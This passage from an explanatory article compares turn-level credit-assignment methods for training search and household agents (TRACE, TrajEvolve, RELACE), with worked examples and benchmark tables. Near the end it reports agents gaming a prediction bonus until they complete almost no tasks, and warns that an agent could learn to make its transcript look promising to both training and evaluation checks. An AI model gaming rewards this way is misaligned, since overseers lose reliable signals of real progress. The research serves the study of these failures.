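TRACE trains agents on hard search questions with known answers. It measures whether each search or opened page makes the known answer easier to predict, which doesn't require a trained scorer.

It divides a run at the tool calls, which are the agent's commands to search, open a page or find text in it. After each call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything so far and gives a probability to each token of the known answer. The remaining gap is

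d = 0.1 − average log-probability of the answer's tokens

The 0.1 keeps the gap above zero when the answer is almost certain. The credit for a call is

δ = ln(d before the call / d after the call)

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of 0.69, whatever the gap's size. Tao and colleagues give two real calls that raised the average log-probability by almost the same amount, from −5.12 to −1.57 and from −10.66 to −7.11. The first gets a credit of 1.18 and the second 0.41, because the first closed a much larger share of its remaining gap.

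In this invented example, the question is where the architect of a certain library was born, and the known answer is Tartu:

| Call | Result | Probability per answer token | Gap d | Credit δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any call | – | 0.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 1. Search for the library | Names the architect | 4.5% | 3.2 | +0.69 |
| 2. Same search, reworded | Nothing new | 4.5% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 3. Open a biography | Says he was born in Tartu | 74% | 0.4 | +2.08 |
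| 4. Open another biography | Agrees | 90% | 0.2 | +0.69 |
| 5. Open a page about a namesake | Says he was born in Riga | 22% | 1.6 | −2.08 |

The agent answers "Riga", which is wrong. The credits add up to ln(6.4/1.6) = 1.39. This total depends only on the starting and ending gaps, so an agent can't raise it by repeating searches.

These credits aren't yet what TRACE trains on. A search often only lists pages, and the gain comes when the agent opens one, so each call also shares in the credit of the next two. TRACE takes a weighted average with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For call 1 this gives

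(0.69 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 2.08) / 2.44 = 0.83

The last three calls also receive part of the outcome score, and more of it the closer they are to the end. TRACE then multiplies each call's total by 0.2 and adds the ordinary outcome score, which keeps the correctness of the final answer as the main goal. If two of eight attempts succeeded, the calls get:

| Call | Credit after look-ahead | Outcome score alone | TRACE |
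|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.83 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| 2 | +0.86 | −0.58 | −0.40 |
| 3 | +0.53 | −0.58 | −0.59 |
| 4 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.83 |
| 5 | −2.08 | −0.58 | −1.18 |

Call 5 now correctly gets the most blame. But call 3, which found the answer, is still penalised, and slightly more than under the outcome score alone. The pointless call 2 gets the least blame because it came just before call 3. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that adding the look-ahead removes the exact protection against padding.

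The weight of 0.2 comes from the paper's list of settings. In a test that varied the weight, the paper reports the best result at 3, though that number may be on a different scale. With a weight of 3 in this example, calls 1 and 2 would get clear rewards, but call 3 would still get −0.75.

### What TRACE achieved

Tao and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on artificial questions that require several documents. A program compared each final answer with the known one. They then tested the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the open web. The table gives the scores in per cent:

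| Training | 4B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model, average of four tests | 30B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| Outcome score, GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| Outcome score, GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

GSPO, a variant of GRPO, adjusts its updates per reply instead of per token. GiGPO adds step-level credit by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same situation.

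In their summary, Tao and colleagues emphasise the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus. Training with GRPO instead, which uses only whether the final answer was right, produced about four fifths of that rise. Turn-level credit added the remaining 5.6 points, and for the larger model TRACE leads GSPO by 2.9 points. TRACE came first among the trained versions on all four tests at both sizes, so luck is a less likely explanation, but Tao and colleagues caution that their controlled comparisons are single training runs.

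The credit formula also affected the results, in the direction the argument for log-ratios predicts. The 4B model scored 35.5 on BrowseComp-Plus with the log-ratio and 32.4 with raw changes in log-probability.

Tao and colleagues also show ten selected runs. In one, the agent had to find the earlier name of a database company. Its first five calls scored 1.16 in total. The sixth, a reworded search, returned the name Errplane and scored 5.44. In a failed run, the agent searched a page for the surname "Bush", found no match and concluded that none of three women had that name, when the right answer was two. The call scored −4.05.

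Searching for the name was reasonable. The agent's mistake was to treat an incomplete page as proof, but TRACE assigns the drop to the call that returned the misleading result. TRACE can also give credit to a poor decision that returns something useful by luck, because it measures what a call returned. In two of the five successful runs, the call with the most credit was a search for the question's full text, which happened to turn up the answer.

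### Removing a step, or revealing the ending

Searches leave the world unchanged, but many agents also move, buy or edit things. *TrajEvolve* and *RELACE* are methods for finding the important steps in such tasks. Both were tested in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one step from a successful run and replays the rest, skipping any later step that has become impossible. If the task still succeeds, the removed step was redundant. Suppose an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom is redundant, and once it is removed, so is the return to the cabinet. The agent still has to open the cabinet to take out the clothes.

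A small model learns from the labels to recognise redundant steps without a replay. During the agent's training, a successful run loses reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps, and each step judged necessary gets a bonus. Wen and colleagues also edit old runs by cutting redundant steps, correcting malformed commands or going back to just before an error, and train the agent on the improved versions.

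*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) leaves the run unchanged and has the model score how likely it was to take each action, once with only what it knew at the time and once with the final result as well. Suppose a shopping agent searched for "red kettle". The model scores this search 0.2 beforehand and 0.6 once it sees the kettle in the basket, a ratio of 3. A click on "next page" scores 0.5 both times, so its ratio is 1. If these were the only two steps, dividing each ratio by their average of 2 would give weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

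RELACE multiplies the final reward by these weights and compares the weighted rewards with those from other attempts that passed through the same situation. Chakrabarti and Indurthi stress that the weights show how relevant an action was in hindsight, not whether it caused the outcome. An action can fit the outcome well without having contributed to it.

With the small Qwen2.5-1.5B model, both methods beat GRPO and GiGPO (success rates in per cent):

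| Paper | Test | GRPO | GiGPO | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajEvolve* | ALFWorld | 78.1 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| *TrajEvolve* | WebShop | 58.3 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| *RELACE* | ALFWorld | 77.9 | 90.9 | 96.4 |
| *RELACE* | WebShop | 71.4 | 73.8 | 79.4 |

We can't tell from these figures which of the two methods is better. The papers' WebShop results for GRPO differ by 13 points, which is more than either method's lead over GiGPO, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi took their comparison figures from other publications. Credit assignment also explains only part of TrajEvolve's gain, since performance fell further when Wen and colleagues removed the edited runs than when they removed the step-level credit.

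The methods also suit different tasks. TrajEvolve's replay can't show whether a step that only gathers information was useful, because the replay succeeds without it. TrajEvolve counts such steps as necessary by default, a rule that would cover nearly every step TRACE's search agents take. TRACE needs a short known answer, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work for a code change across several files or a request where the user has no single right answer in mind.

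None of the three methods would clearly find the misread date in turn 12 of the billing task. Tao and colleagues leave open the case where the correct result is a long piece of code, as it is here. TrajEvolve replays only successful runs. In a failed run, it looks for the first step that is invalid or that its model labels redundant, and the misread date is neither. In RELACE, a failed run has a reward of zero, which stays zero whatever weight it is multiplied by. It can assign blame to turn 12 only by comparing the run with a better attempt that passed through exactly the same situation.

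### When denser credit misleads

More detailed credit doesn't always help. GiGPO beat GRPO on the household and shopping tasks but scored lower on every search average. Search agents probably return to identical situations less often, which leaves GiGPO with little to compare.

Even when situations repeat, a few attempts can give a misleading estimate of how good an action is. Suppose eight attempts reach the same page of an online shop. Seven click on the first product, and four of those succeed. One clicks on an advertisement and succeeds by luck. The advertisement then has a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the first product. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that rare, lucky actions like this can get far too much credit and make training unstable. Their correction gives less weight to estimates based on few attempts.

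Looking further ahead can also hurt performance. The widest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried scored 28.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly below GRPO's 30.0. One variant in *RELACE* applied the hindsight weights to an action but not to the actions it was compared with. Its success rate in WebShop peaked at 60.9 per cent, well below GiGPO's 73.8.

The most dramatic failures came from adding a reward at every step. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded agents for predicting what they would see next. Each step earned a tenth of the change in prediction accuracy, so the total for an episode could never exceed 0.1, while success in ALFWorld earned 10. All eleven training runs that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed, not counting tests in a simple artificial environment, where learning only stalled. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly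 but completing almost no tasks.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains how this can happen. Suppose four attempts all fail and receive bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for their predictions. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides, the scores are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. They would be the same if the bonuses were ten times smaller. So when every attempt fails, the prediction bonus affects training as strongly as a normal reward, and the agent learns to stay where nothing surprising happens. Wang tried three sizes of bonus over a tenfold range, and training collapsed with each. When he removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents without the bonus.

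Wang's experiments support TRACE's choice to add its turn-level credit without dividing it by the group's standard deviation. They also show that limiting the total reward doesn't limit its effect on training. They aren't direct evidence against methods that split up the outcome, because they concern a bonus for something other than the task.

A misleading credit signal can be hard to notice if designers use a similar signal to test the agent. Chen and colleagues warn that step-level measures for training and for evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that learned to make its transcript look promising could then score well in both training and evaluation.

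### When a person gives the final verdict

In the TRACE, TrajEvolve and RELACE experiments, a program immediately scored every run as a success or failure by a fixed rule. The results therefore show that assigning credit more finely within a run can help when the final score is reliable. Human feedback may be less reliable. For example, a person who asks an agent for a market report may look at it a week later, read only the summary and click thumbs-up.

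Mistaken verdicts do more damage when the learner compares attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but a person wrongly approves one. That attempt gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the approved attempt had 50 turns, all 50 get +2.65, which is more than the +1.73 for a real success in the billing example. Dividing the credit more finely wouldn't correct the verdict. RELACE would look for the actions that best fit the wrongly approved result.

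A verdict based on only part of the output introduces a different error. If the reader of the market report checks only the summary and gives a thumbs-up, only the turns that improved the summary deserve credit. A method that spread her approval over the whole run would also reinforce a turn that invented a figure in an appendix she didn't check.

People also rarely give these methods the data they need. A user normally sees one run of a task, not eight. TRACE needs a known answer to predict, but the user often has none because she is using the agent to find it. TrajEvolve has to check whether the task still succeeds each time it removes a step, so a run of 50 turns could require 50 more verdicts from her. RED comes closest to using ordinary human feedback, because its reward model can learn from comparisons people have already made, but it has the problem of scoring unfinished work.

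The tested runs were also short. In a set of 830 test runs that Tao and colleagues analysed, agents made about 4.5 tool calls each, although the training allowed up to 60. Successful ALFWorld runs in Wen and colleagues' comparison took between 8 and 11 steps on average. A person could read every step of a run that short and point to the bad one. In a run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, she would need help. A designer could use a method like TRACE to select the few turns where the expected result changed most and ask her about those. She might then notice the misread date in turn 12, if the method had selected that turn.
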